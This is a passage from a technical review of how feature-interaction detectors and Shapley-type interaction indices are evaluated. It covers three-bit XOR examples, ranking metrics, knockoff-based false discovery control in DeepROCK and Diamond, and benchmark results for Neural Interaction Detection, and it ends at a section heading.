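Researchers often read a positive pair score as synergy, where two features achieve more together, and a negative one as redundancy, where they carry overlapping information. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses three-bit exclusive or to argue against this reading. Its conflation theorem, which assumes uniform reference inputs and a model that computes the function exactly, divides the indices into two groups. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order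 versions of k-SII give every pair zero "at order two". The Shapley interaction index, order-two k-SII and the related index kADD-SHAP give every pair ¼ or −¼.

Neither answer describes the function well. Zeros leave out the joint effect, and values of ¼ make a three-way effect look like three pairwise ones. The sign also does not distinguish synergy from redundancy, because it is positive when the output is 1 and negative when the output is 0, even though the three bits combine in the same way in both cases.

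Aghilar and colleagues instead propose three numbers per feature, based on how much adding the feature reduces the squared error. Uniqueness is the smallest reduction from adding the feature to any set of the other features. Redundancy is the reduction from adding the feature alone, minus uniqueness. Synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from adding the feature alone. In three-bit exclusive or, the expected squared error is ½ while any bit is missing and 0 once all three are present. Adding a bit reduces the error only if the other two are already present, so each bit has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy ½.

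We can tell from these numbers that a bit is useless without others, but not how many others it needs. In two-bit exclusive or, the error is also ½ until both bits are present, so each bit again gets 0, 0 and ½. An index with explanation order three distinguishes the two functions because it gives a value to the triple. The theorem concerns only pair values, and Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure on one minimal example, not a general impossibility.

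### What changes with the explanation order

The theorem's claim about Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap holds only if the explanation order is at least three. The proof assumes that each index's value for a pair depends only on that pair's Möbius coefficient. A calculation for an input where the output is 1 shows that this assumption is false for both indices at order two.

The four-term difference for features 1 and 2 is ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0 when feature 3 is absent and 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½ when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights each case by ½, so the pair's value is ½ × ½ = ¼. Shapley-Taylor at order two weights them by ⅔ and ⅓, respectively, so the value is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙.

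For Faith-Shap at order two, symmetry means that all single features share one value, a, and all pairs share another, b. The fitted output is ½ + a with one feature present, ½ + 2a + b with two and ½ + 3a + 3b with three. The true outputs are ½, ½ and 1. The last must match exactly, so b = ⅙ − a. With three features, the fit gives the same weight to sets of one and sets of two, so it minimises

a² + (2a + b)² = a² + (a + ⅙)²

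The minimum is at a = −1/12, which makes b = ¼. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up Faith-Shap with a closed formula that gives the same answer. The formula corrects each Möbius coefficient by adding a term from sets larger than the explanation order. For a pair at order two, that term is half of the triple's coefficient.

At order three, no set is larger than the explanation order, so Faith-Shap's correction is zero and each pair gets its Möbius coefficient, 0. Shapley-Taylor does the same, because pairs are now smaller than the largest sets allowed. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair ¼, because its formula doesn't include the explanation order. When the output is 0, every value in the table changes sign.

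| Index | Single feature, order 2 | Pair, order 2 | Pair, order 3 | Triple, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Shapley interaction index | ⅙ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅙ | 0 | ½ |
| Faith-Shap | −1/12 | ¼ | 0 | ½ |

The first two columns also illustrate the arguments for the different indices. The three bits together raise the output by ½, from ½ to 1. At order two, the values of Shapley-Taylor and of Faith-Shap each add up to that increase, while those of the Shapley interaction index add up to 1¼. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index can therefore amplify interactions. In its favour, a pair's value has a direct meaning. It is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. The pair's value also stays the same when a user asks for a longer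 explanation.

Shapley-Taylor keeps higher-order effects out of smaller sets but assigns all of them to sets of the largest size. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and note that raising the explanation order reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. *Faith-Shap* rejects the rule behind this behaviour as unintuitive and instead seeks the best approximation over all feature subsets. In this example, however, that approach gives a value of −1/12 to single bits that change nothing on their own.

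Aghilar and colleagues checked their theorem by computer on all 16 inputs of a version of the function with a fourth, irrelevant bit. All 96 checks passed. Some confirmed that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give pairs a value of zero, so those checks must have used an explanation order of at least three. They also trained small networks on the function, divided the size of their own measures by the size of each index's pair value, and took a high ratio as a sign that the index loses information.

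Faith-Shap and kADD-SHAP both had a ratio of 411.88, and both had 110.68 on a second dataset, which mixed exclusive or with AND. These ratios do not reproduce the theorem's two groups. They would have been far apart if Faith-Shap had given pairs nearly zero while kADD-SHAP gave them ¼. An explanation order of two would account for the match, because Faith-Shap then also gives pairs ¼.

The size of the ratios is also odd. For the exact function, a pair's synergy is ½ and its Shapley interaction value is ¼, so their ratio is 2, but the reported average for that index was 411.14. The average could be this high because the index is close to zero for pairs containing the irrelevant bit, or because positive and negative values cancel before the division. Either way, the ratio is a poor measure of how much of the three-way effect an index misses.

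A third dataset tested the proposed measures more directly. Its eight features included a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and a feature that acts alone. The method is supposed to separate uniqueness, synergy and redundancy. Its estimates correlated with the planted roles at 0.978 for uniqueness and 0.912 for synergy between pairs, but at only 0.261 for redundancy between pairs, so it did not reliably find redundancy.

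Aghilar and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2 small, an early language model, treating ten of its attention heads (components that move information between words) as features. They report that heads with the same role mostly duplicated one another, as they had predicted, but their averages for the ten heads show the opposite. Synergy exceeded redundancy among the heads that copy names to the output (0.272 against 0.165) and among those that suppress the repeated name (0.200 against 0.039). With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher in both groups. Nobody planted these interactions, so there is no ground truth for checking which result is right.

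### Three pairs without a triple

The function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ has no three-way interaction under the non-additivity definition, and the other definitions agree. The triple's functional ANOVA part is zero for independent features, and its Möbius coefficient is zero for any fixed reference input. Because the function has no higher-order effects, the Shapley-type indices give each pair its Möbius coefficient at both order two and order three.

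Neural Interaction Detection can still report a triple, and an algebraic identity suggests why:

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂² − ½x₃²

A network can learn the first square with units that give all three features about the same weight, and the other squares as one-feature curves. Neural Interaction Detection scores a set at each unit by the smallest weight among its features, so the triple scores almost as high as any pair. For each set size, the higher-order version of the method considers only the set with the largest weights at each unit. Small differences between the weights decide which pair that is, so the pair scores are split three ways, while every unit adds to the triple's score. The triple can then rank first, in which case the method removes its three pairs from the list as redundant, even though they are the correct answers.

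The detector is partly right about the network it examined. ReLU units can only approximate the square with straight pieces, and a piecewise linear function of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ contains a three-way interaction around its bends. This interaction shrinks as the approximation improves, but it is always present under the strict yes-or-no definition. The detector still ranks this weak interaction, which is absent from the planted function, far too high.

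### Counting every pair inside a larger interaction

Tests of pairwise detectors need a list of true pairs even when the function contains larger interactions. Tsang et al. follow Sorokina et al. and Lou et al. in counting every pair inside a higher-order term as true. This convention is justified because features that interact non-additively as a set also interact in pairs.

The convention suits methods, such as Additive Groves, that test whether a model needs to combine two features. If no tree may use both x₈ and x₉, the model cannot fit x₈x₉x₁₀, so its accuracy falls and the test reports the pair. The Shapley interaction index also does well because it gives each pair half of the triple's coefficient.

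Methods that average over the remaining features score lower because they miss some true pairs. For x₈x₉x₁₀, with independent inputs centred on zero, the partial dependence on features 8 and 9 is flat, so the H-statistic cannot detect their interaction. FAST compares average outputs in four quadrants, and for this term all four averages are zero. Analysis of variance and hierarchical lasso also miss the interaction if they include only pairwise products, because x₈x₉ is uncorrelated with x₈x₉x₁₀. A method that measured the pairwise functional ANOVA parts of F5 without error would rank five true pairs first and leave the other three tied with 37 false ones, for an AUC of about 0.81 if ties count half.

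A test that uses only pair values also penalizes Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order three. For three-bit exclusive or, they assign the whole effect to the triple, as the Möbius coefficients do, so the test records three missed pairs. At order two, both indices give those pairs nonzero values and pass. A comparison of indices can therefore depend on the order, a software setting unrelated to how well they measure the model.

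How much the convention matters depends on the input range. Lou and colleagues tested FAST on F1, whose features are all positive. Averaging products of positive features leaves pairwise parts. If x₈, x₉ and x₁₀ ranged from 0 to 1 in F5, the average of x₈x₉x₁₀ over x₁₀ would be ½x₈x₉, and all eight pairs would count as true under functional ANOVA as well.

Pairwise scoring also uses the same list of true pairs for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃, so it cannot distinguish them. For higher-order detectors, Tsang and colleagues count only the largest interacting sets as true and ignore their subsets in the score. A detector that finds only the three pairs inside x₁x₂x₃ gets no credit, although it would have a perfect score in the pairwise test.

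## How recovery is scored

The experimenter decides which pairs count as true, and the rest are null pairs. Under the non-additivity definition, F5 has 8 true pairs and 37 null pairs. A detector gives each of the 45 pairs a score, and a metric summarizes the resulting ranking as one number. One ranking can score higher than another on one metric and lower on a different one, so the choice of metric can determine which detector appears better.

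### One mistake among 45 pairs

AUC is the chance that a true pair outranks a null pair. F5 has 8 true pairs and 37 null pairs, so its AUC is based on 8 × 37 = 296 comparisons. If a detector's only mistake is to rank one null pair first, all 8 true pairs rank below that pair, and the AUC is 288/296 = 0.973. If its only mistake is to rank one true pair last, that pair ranks below all 37 null pairs, and the AUC is 259/296 = 0.875.

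Top-rank recall, a metric from Tsang and colleagues, puts the two rankings in the opposite order. It is the share of true interactions ranked before the first false one, so the ranking with a null pair at the top gets 0 and the ranking with a true pair at the bottom gets 7/8. Precision at k, the share of the top k pairs that are true, is 7/8 for both rankings at k = 8.

| Ranking of the 45 pairs | AUC | Precision at 8 | Top-rank recall |
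|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One null pair first, the rest perfect | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0 |
| One true pair last, the rest perfect | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Random, on average | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

AUC rises when a detector keeps true pairs out of the bottom of the list, where few users look. Top-rank recall suits someone who will follow up the first few findings with expensive experiments, but a single pair can move it from 1 to 0. Tsang and colleagues therefore averaged it over ten trials per function, after dropping the highest and lowest. They ran the much slower Additive Groves only once per function, so their finding that the two methods have similar top-rank recall is based on an average for one method and a single run for the other.

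Precision at k depends on the choice of k. In Oh's evaluation, k is the number of true pairs, so precision equals the share of true pairs found. This is a sensible choice in a synthetic test, but on real data nobody knows how many true pairs there are.

### Scoring the strengths

Rank correlation with the true magnitudes measures whether a detector ranks strong interactions above weak ones, which the previous metrics do not. It is 1 if the detector orders the pairs by true strength and −1 if it reverses that order. The experimenter has to choose a definition of strength, and the choice matters because functional ANOVA gives three of F5's eight true pairs a strength of zero.

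The result also depends on whether the calculation includes the null pairs. Suppose that eight true pairs have eight different strengths, and a detector reverses their order but gives every null pair exactly zero. The rank correlation is −1 among the true pairs but 0.975 over all 45 pairs, because the detector still separates true pairs from null ones. If the detector instead orders the true pairs correctly but gives the null pairs small, unequal scores below them, the correlation over all 45 pairs is only 0.67, because the null pairs have equal true strengths but unequal scores. It is therefore clearer to calculate the correlation among the true pairs alone and judge the null pairs separately.

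One metric is the largest value given to a null pair. In the earlier example of a fitted model, x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃x₄ + 0.5x₁x₂, the largest null value is 0.5 and the true pair gets 4. Multiplying the output by ten multiplies both values by ten, so the null value is hard to interpret unless it is divided by the smallest value given to a true pair or by the output's standard deviation. The metric isn't sufficient by itself, because a detector that returns zero for every pair gets a perfect score. The largest null value also tends to rise with the number of null pairs, because there are more chances for a high value.

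### A thousand features

If only a few of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features are true, an AUC of 0.99 means that about 5,000 null pairs rank above a true pair on average. On F5, the same AUC means that fewer than one does. On the larger problem, a detector would need an AUC of about 0.999998 for that average to fall to one.

Very different rankings can also have the same average. With eight true pairs among 1,000 features, a detector that puts seven at the top and the eighth below about 40,000 null pairs has an AUC of 0.99. A detector that puts about 5,000 null pairs above all eight has the same AUC. Precision at 8 is 7/8 for the first detector and 0 for the second. The average relative rank, used in tests with planted grammar rules, needs the same caution because it also measures position relative to the length of the list.

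### Additive controls

AUC is undefined for an additive function because there are no true pairs to compare with the null pairs. With 0 × 45 comparisons, the share of wins is 0/0. AUC is also undefined when every pair interacts, because there are no null pairs. Top-rank recall and rank correlation are undefined on an additive control too, rank correlation because all the true magnitudes are equal. Precision at k is defined, but it is 0 for every detector.

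An average AUC over a test suite therefore cannot include the functions that test whether a detector reports interactions that don't exist. The largest null value can still be used on these functions. The number of pairs a method reports as interactions can also be used, if the method has a rule for deciding which pairs to report.

### From a ranking to a cutoff

A ranking of interactions always puts one first, even if no features interact, so it needs a cutoff. Tsang and colleagues choose the cutoff by prediction error. They start with an additive model that has one small network per feature, then add a small network for each interaction in ranked order until the model predicts held-out data as well as the original network. On California house prices, two interactions typically closed 99 per cent of the gap between the additive model and the full network. This cutoff selects interactions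 that help prediction, but it doesn't limit how many of them are false.

The false discovery proportion is the share of a method's reported pairs that are null. Error control limits the false discovery rate, which is the average of this proportion over repeated datasets. Power is the share of true pairs that the method reports. If a method reports all 8 true pairs of F5 and 2 null pairs, its power is 1 and its false discovery proportion is 0.2.

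When a method reports nothing, its proportion of false discoveries is 0/0, which *False Discovery Rate Control in Cancer Biomarker Selection Using Knockoffs* sets to 0. With this convention, the false discovery rate is also defined on additive controls, where the proportion is 0 if the method reports nothing and 1 if it reports anything. A target of 0.2 therefore allows a false alarm in at most one additive dataset in five. Because a method can meet any target by reporting nothing, its false discovery rate should be reported with its power.

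Standard procedures for controlling the false discovery rate start from a p-value for each pair, which is the chance of a score at least as high if the pair does not interact. Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) argue in *DeepROCK* that the field has no way to obtain meaningful p-values for interactions in deep networks, so they use knockoffs instead.

### How knockoffs work

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that serves as a control. *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters* traces the idea to a 2015 method by Barber and Candès for linear models. Its 2018 successor, called model-X knockoffs, also covers nonlinear ones. The copies must satisfy two conditions:

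- Swapping any of the features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
- Once the original features are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about the output.

The first condition ensures that a knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original. Shuffling a column would destroy these correlations. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one can then appear more important than its shuffled copy, even though both are irrelevant.

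To select single features, the analyst trains a model on originals and knockoffs together and subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of its original. For an irrelevant feature, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones. For a threshold t, the estimated false discovery rate is

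(1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number of differences at or above t)

If ten features pass the threshold t and one difference is at or below −t, the estimate is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. The analyst uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate within the target. *DeepPINK* (2018) applies the method to neural networks and states that it controls the false discovery rate for single features in finite samples, regardless of how the output depends on those features.

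### Counting false pairs

DeepROCK extends this to pairs. Its network first combines each feature with its knockoff in a separate unit, where the two start with equal weights and compete during training. The combined values then enter an ordinary network. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Diamond, a more general method that also works with tree ensembles, transformers and other models.

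With 30 features and 30 knockoffs, there are 1,740 pairs, excluding those that match a feature with its own knockoff. Of these, 435 contain two originals, 870 are mixed and 435 contain two knockoffs. The methods score all of them and use the knockoff pairs to estimate how many of the original pairs above a threshold are false.

The estimate comes from a method for detecting linked peptides and covers two kinds of false pair. If both features are irrelevant, replacing either with its knockoff should make no difference, so for each such original pair above the threshold we expect two mixed pairs and one pair of knockoffs. If only one feature is relevant, we expect one mixed pair for each original pair. If M mixed pairs and D pairs of knockoffs pass the threshold, we estimate D false original pairs of the first kind, which account for 2D of the mixed pairs. The remaining mixed pairs give an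 estimate of M − 2D false original pairs of the second kind, so the total is D + (M − 2D) = M − D.

Suppose 12 original pairs, 5 mixed pairs and 2 pairs of knockoffs pass a threshold. The estimated number of false original pairs is 5 − 2 = 3. Diamond divides this by the 12 original pairs, which gives 0.25, and raises the threshold if the target is 0.2. The formula printed for DeepROCK divides by all 19 pairs, which gives 0.16. This is below the target, so the threshold stands.

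Diamond's denominator is the right one because the user sees only the original pairs. With DeepROCK's denominator, accepting every pair in the dataset gives an estimated error rate of (870 − 435)/1,740 = 0.25, even if all 435 original pairs are false. DeepROCK's error rates in simulation were still low, so its code may differ from the formula, or its corrected scores may have compensated for the denominator.

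Diamond's rule can raise too many false alarms on additive controls because it omits the 1 that the single-feature rule adds to the count of false discoveries. If nothing interacts and originals and knockoffs score alike, the top pair has a 435/1,740 chance, or one in four, of containing two originals. When it does, no knockoff pair has passed yet, so the estimated false discovery rate is 0/1 = 0 and the rule reports the pair. The method would therefore raise a false alarm on at least 25 per cent of such datasets, more than a target of 0.2 allows. The simulations could not reveal this because all ten test functions contain interactions.

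### Why raw interaction scores break the guarantee

The counting argument does not cover pairs of relevant features that do not interact. All 37 null pairs of F5 are of this kind, since all ten of its features are relevant. Their raw scores tend to be high. DeepROCK's weight-based score, for example, multiplies the two features' weights into each hidden unit, so two features with strong main effects can get a high score without interacting. A knockoff hardly affects the output, so pairs that contain a knockoff get low scores.

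In the worst case, all 45 pairs among F5's ten features outrank every knockoff pair. The estimated number of false pairs is then zero, but 37 of the 45 are false, so the actual false discovery proportion is 82 per cent. Knockoffs only work as controls if null pairs score like pairs containing knockoffs, and here the null pairs score higher.

DeepROCK corrects for this by dividing the size of a pair's raw score by the square root of the product of the two features' individual importance scores. Suppose two relevant features with importance 2 and 0.5 have a raw interaction score of 0.06, while two knockoffs with importance 0.02 each have a raw score of 0.0012. The first score is divided by 1 and the second by 0.02, so both pairs end up with 0.06. Dividing by a small number can inflate noise, much as it does in the H-statistic.

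Diamond instead models each raw score as the sum of a contribution from each feature's importance, a bias specific to the features, noise and the interaction. It estimates the first two parts with a regression over all pairs and subtracts them, and the remainder becomes the new score. This relies on most pairs not interacting. If nearly all pairs of important features did interact, as Tsang and colleagues' detector suggested for letter images, the regression could attribute the interactions to feature importance, and Diamond would subtract them too.

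Chen and colleagues say Diamond guarantees control of the false discovery rate, but their evidence for pairs comes from simulations. The guarantee proven for single features does not automatically extend to pairs, because the proof does not cover the corrections or the way the rule counts false pairs.

### What the simulations found

The two methods were tested with the same simulation design. Each of F1 to F10 generated 20,000 data points, half for training and half for testing, with 20 irrelevant features added to the original ten. Every experiment ran 20 times with a target false discovery rate of 0.2. Both papers plot the achieved false discovery rates and power but do not give the values in the text.

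For DeepROCK, Chen and colleagues found that uncorrected scores had nearly perfect power but exceeded the target rate. The worst case for F5 would look like this, with every true pair reported along with many null ones. The correction brought the rate well below 0.2 and left AUC about the same, except on F7 with the weight-based score, where the ranking became worse. AUC would therefore have barely shown that only the corrected version controlled errors. Feeding each feature and its knockoff through a shared unit greatly increased power.

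Diamond controlled the rate with every type of model tested, but not when the correction was left out. Power was highest with ordinary feedforward networks and transformers, and lower with convolutional networks, which suit images better than tables. Three alternative methods reported high power but failed to control the rate. Two used p-values from a permutation procedure, and the third estimated an error rate for each feature and gave each pair the higher of its two features' rates. The third was bound to perform poorly, because two features can both be relevant without interacting.

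Chen and colleagues also replaced Diamond's knockoffs with independently shuffled columns, as an example of invalid knockoffs. The false discovery rate stayed under control, though power fell. They conclude that Diamond is robust to poor knockoffs, but they don't mention any correlation between the simulated features. If the features are independent, shuffling destroys no correlations, and the shuffled columns are practically valid knockoffs. The test is therefore weak evidence of robustness on real data with correlated features.

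The input range is another possible problem. Both papers draw all features uniformly between 0 and 1, while Tsang and colleagues used −1 to 1 for every function except F1. On the narrower range, (6, 7) is no longer a true pair of F5. If the list still included it, a method that correctly left it out would lose power. The problem is worse for F1, where earlier tests kept x₁₀ above 0.6. If x₁₀ can approach zero, x₉/x₁₀ has no finite average and a few extreme points dominate the data. Diamond illustrates its correction on F1, so it is worth checking which range the code used.

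The standard for a false discovery was looser on real data. DeepROCK looked for interactions between proteins that regulate genes in fruit fly embryos, with a target false discovery rate of 0.1. It reported 17 interactions with one importance score and 14 with another, of which 12 and 11 appeared in a list of known interactions or a database of experimental results. The remaining 29 and 21 per cent may include real interactions that nobody has recorded yet.

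Chen and colleagues explain the unsupported findings as transitive effects, in which proteins 1 and 3 appear to interact because both interact with protein 2. That may be right, but such a pair would count as a false positive in a synthetic test. In F3, for example, features 1 and 2 interact, as do features 2 and 3, but (1, 3) is a null pair.

### A test without knockoffs

Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, take a different approach. The user chooses one or more features, and the test asks whether any of them takes part in any interaction. It compares the fitted model f with an interaction-free version g, which adds the partial dependence on each chosen feature to the joint partial dependence on all the other features. The statistic starts from the difference

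Var(f) − Var(g)

For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, f has variance 3 and g has variance 2. The difference is 1, which is the variance of x₁x₂. This difference also equals the covariance of f + g and f − g, so each test point contributes one product of those two terms, and a standard Z-test checks whether the average product is zero. The test works with any prediction model and requires no retraining.

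In simulations with linear models of five features, the test kept false positives at the intended 5 per cent. Power reached about 0.8 with at most 200 data points when the features had little or no correlation, but stronger correlation reduced it. The false-positive result is less informative than it looks, at least for the main example, because the fitted model there had no terms that could combine the tested features with others, so f and g differed only by a constant. A flexible model that has learned a spurious interaction from noise is a harder case.

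In more realistic simulations, Welchowski and Edelmann used random forests and data modelled on 1,000 credit applications. They planted interactions by averaging two kinds of forest. Forests whose trees split only once are additive, while deeper forests restricted to two features can contain an interaction between them. With independent features, the false-positive rate was about 5 per cent, and 200 to 300 data points gave a power of 0.8. With dependent features, the test needed 250 to 400 points for the same power, and the false-positive rate rose slightly with sample size when the user tested two or three features together.

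Recovery can also be scored by testing whether the interactions reduce prediction error. In one such test, a spline model that could learn pairwise interactions was fitted to data from a function with or without a planted sin(πx₁x₂) term. The false positive rate stayed slightly below 5 per cent, and 100 data points were enough for a power above 0.8.

The test can't replace DeepROCK or Diamond because it does not identify pairs. In F5, features 1 and 4 do not interact with each other, but testing them together should give a positive result because each interacts with another feature. The 5 per cent error rate also applies to each test, not to the share of findings that are false, so testing 20 irrelevant features separately would produce one false positive on average. Users could apply a standard false discovery procedure to the p-values, but this would identify features that interact with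 something, not the pairs that interact.

Correlated features can also make the test miss an interaction. One example is x₁x₂ − 0.625x₁², where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The interaction-free version is −0.625x₁² plus a constant. Both functions have a variance of 0.78, so the difference in variance is zero and the test can't detect the interaction at any sample size.

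## Detecting planted interactions in trained models

Tsang and colleagues published Neural Interaction Detection in 2017, together with the ten test functions. Its networks are tiny by current standards, and its scores are mostly of historical interest. But the results are detailed enough to trace many of the errors to either the detector or the trained model.

### From weights to a ranking

Two features can interact in a feedforward network only if paths from both of them reach a common hidden unit, because the network simply adds up everything else at the output. This condition alone does not narrow the search, since trained weights are rarely exactly zero. Tsang and colleagues therefore give each set of features S a score at each unit i of the first hidden layer:

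ωᵢ(S) = zᵢ · min |Wᵢⱼ|, taken over the features j in S

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j into unit i, and zᵢ is unit i's influence on the output. We compute zᵢ by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adding up the products. With ReLU units, a change in the unit's value changes the output by at most zᵢ times as much.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 from features 3, 4 and 1, and an influence of 1. The pair (3, 4) scores 0.7 at this unit, and any set that includes feature 1 scores at most 0.1. The pairwise version of the method scores every pair at every unit and adds up each pair's scores. The higher-order version takes the two features with the largest weights at each unit, then the top three, and so on. Here that gives {3, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. With ten features, each unit yields nine of the 1,013 possible sets.

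The formula ignores signs, so it doesn't account for cancellation between units. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which equals x₁ + x₂ when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, contains an interaction, and the formula gives the pair a score of 1. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) always equals x₁ + x₂, so it contains no interaction, yet the pair scores 2. Tsang and colleagues discuss this kind of counterexample and consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation would still inflate a score.

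### The comparison on ten functions

The main network had four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 ReLU units. It was trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes unimportant ones towards zero. Tsang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by prediction error on the third of their 30,000 points set aside for tuning. They also trained a variant that adds the outputs of small univariate networks, one for each feature, to the main network's output. These small networks can model main effects so that the main network doesn't have to.

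For each function, they ran ten trials and dropped the two with the highest and lowest AUC. They did the same for Additive Groves, but the other three methods give the same result every time. In the table, the H-statistic is calculated on RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's ensemble of rules.

| Function | ANOVA | Hierarchical lasso | H-statistic | Additive Groves | Network | Network with univariate parts |
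|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.992 | 1.00 | 0.754 | 1.00 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| F2 | 0.468 | 0.636 | 0.698 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.815 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| F4 | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.689 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F5 | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.797 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F6 | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.811 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.726 | 0.571 | 0.666 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | 0.929 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
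| F9 | 0.783 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.808 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | 0.765 | 0.583 | 0.876 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The networks' lead over Additive Groves depends on two functions, F5 and F6. Without them, Additive Groves averages 0.93, the plain network 0.91 and the network with univariate parts 0.93. A different choice of ten functions could easily have put Additive Groves ahead.

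### What each model can fit

Hierarchical lasso fits a regression with a product term xᵢxⱼ for each pair and sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. When the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, a product term can detect a planted interaction only if the two are correlated. The term x₈x₉x₁₀ in F5 does not correlate with x₈x₉. The fraction 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) does not correlate with x₁x₂, because the fraction stays the same when x₁ changes sign. The method can therefore find only the pairs (4, 5) and (6, 7).

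If it ranks those two pairs first and gives every other pair zero, the six missed pairs tie with the null pairs, and each tie counts as half a correct comparison. The AUC is (2 + 3)/8 = 0.625, which is the reported value. The same calculation also gives the reported AUC for four more functions.

| Function | True pairs | Pairs a product term can find | Expected AUC | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
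| F2 | 11 | 3 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| F5 | 8 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| F7 | 14 | 2 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| F8 | 12 | 11 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| F10 | 6 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The calculation for F2 assumes that the code used |x₇| where the printed formula has no real value, and the exact match suggests that it did. On the other functions with inputs between −1 and 1, the agreement is only approximate. F1 has positive inputs, so its terms correlate with products, and hierarchical lasso scores 1.00. The method's low average score therefore comes almost entirely from its model, which cannot represent most of the planted interactions. Analysis of variance uses a similar model but does not set weak terms to zero, so its ranking of the missed pairs is random.

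Rule ensembles can represent all these interactions, at least roughly, so something else must explain the H-statistic's low average. Part of the explanation is how a true pair is defined. On F5, a perfect measure of pairwise functional ANOVA parts would miss the three pairs inside x₈x₉x₁₀ and score about 0.81. The H-statistic scored 0.797. It also tends to favour features with little influence, which may explain its score of 0.754 on F1, where even the two quadratic methods were nearly perfect.

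Additive Groves tests for interactions directly, and it was perfect or nearly perfect on four functions. Tsang and colleagues suggest that its tree-based model lacks the capacity to model F5, F6 and F8. Trees approximate a smooth curve in steps, and the resulting error can hide a weak interaction. In F5, for example, only about 4 per cent of the variance of √exp(x₄ + x₅) comes from interaction, so preventing the trees from combining the two features reduces accuracy only slightly.

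### Recovering higher-order interactions

In tests at several levels of random noise, Neural Interaction Detection had top-rank recall similar to that of Additive Groves. It was also orders of magnitude faster, because it does not test each set of features separately.

A harder test used 200 features, 10,000 data points and yes-or-no labels, with planted products of two to five features and no noise. The comparison method, Shooter, searches specifically for products and found at least 96 per cent of those of each size. Neural Interaction Detection found 19 to 30 per cent. About 90 per cent of the pairs and triples it reported were correct, compared with only 60 per cent of the four-way interactions and 73 per cent of the five-way interactions.

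Recall is low because of how the method proposes sets. At each unit, the top pair is contained in the top triple, the triple in the top four, and so on. Many of the planted products were not nested in this way. The network's first layer also had only 100 units, so the method could propose at most 100 different sets of each size. Shooter, however, would lose its advantage on functions that are not products, such as |x₆ + x₇|.

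Higher-order recovery can also fail by splitting an interaction into smaller ones, as may have happened on F5. The method added a median of six interactions before the cutoff, with an average size of 2.2, although F5 has four planted interactions with an average size of 2.5. Splitting one of F5's two triples into three pairs would produce six sets with an average size of 2.17. In that case, the method would have found the right features but missed the three-way interaction among them.

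### Choosing the minimum

Tsang and colleagues used the results on this suite to justify looking only at the first hidden layer and choosing the minimum. The competing methods were not adjusted to the suite in the same way.

Tsang and colleagues wanted a score that is zero when one weight is zero, never falls when a weight grows, and depends more on small weights than on large ones. These requirements rule out three of the six averages (the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean), so the choice was among the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum.

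Mathematics also favours the minimum. For a single unit ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1, Tsang and colleagues found the quadratic function that fits it best. If a₂ is the smaller weight in absolute size, the coefficient of x₁x₂ has the size

¾ · |a₂| · (1 − a₂²/(5a₁²))

The factor in brackets varies only between 0.8 and 1, so the interaction is almost proportional to the smaller weight. Reducing the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1) cuts the coefficient to 12 per cent of its original value, while the minimum of the weights falls to 10 per cent, their harmonic mean to 18 per cent and their geometric mean to 32 per cent.

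The best protection against selection is to test on other functions, which Tsang and colleagues did twice, using pairwise products. With 200 features and 73 true pairs, their method had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.925 for FHIM, a regression method designed for products. With 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, its AUC was 0.984. The minimum therefore works beyond the suite, though products are less varied than the suite's interactions. With 1,000 features, an AUC of 0.984 also means that about 8,000 null pairs rank above a true pair on average.

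### When the network learns a different function

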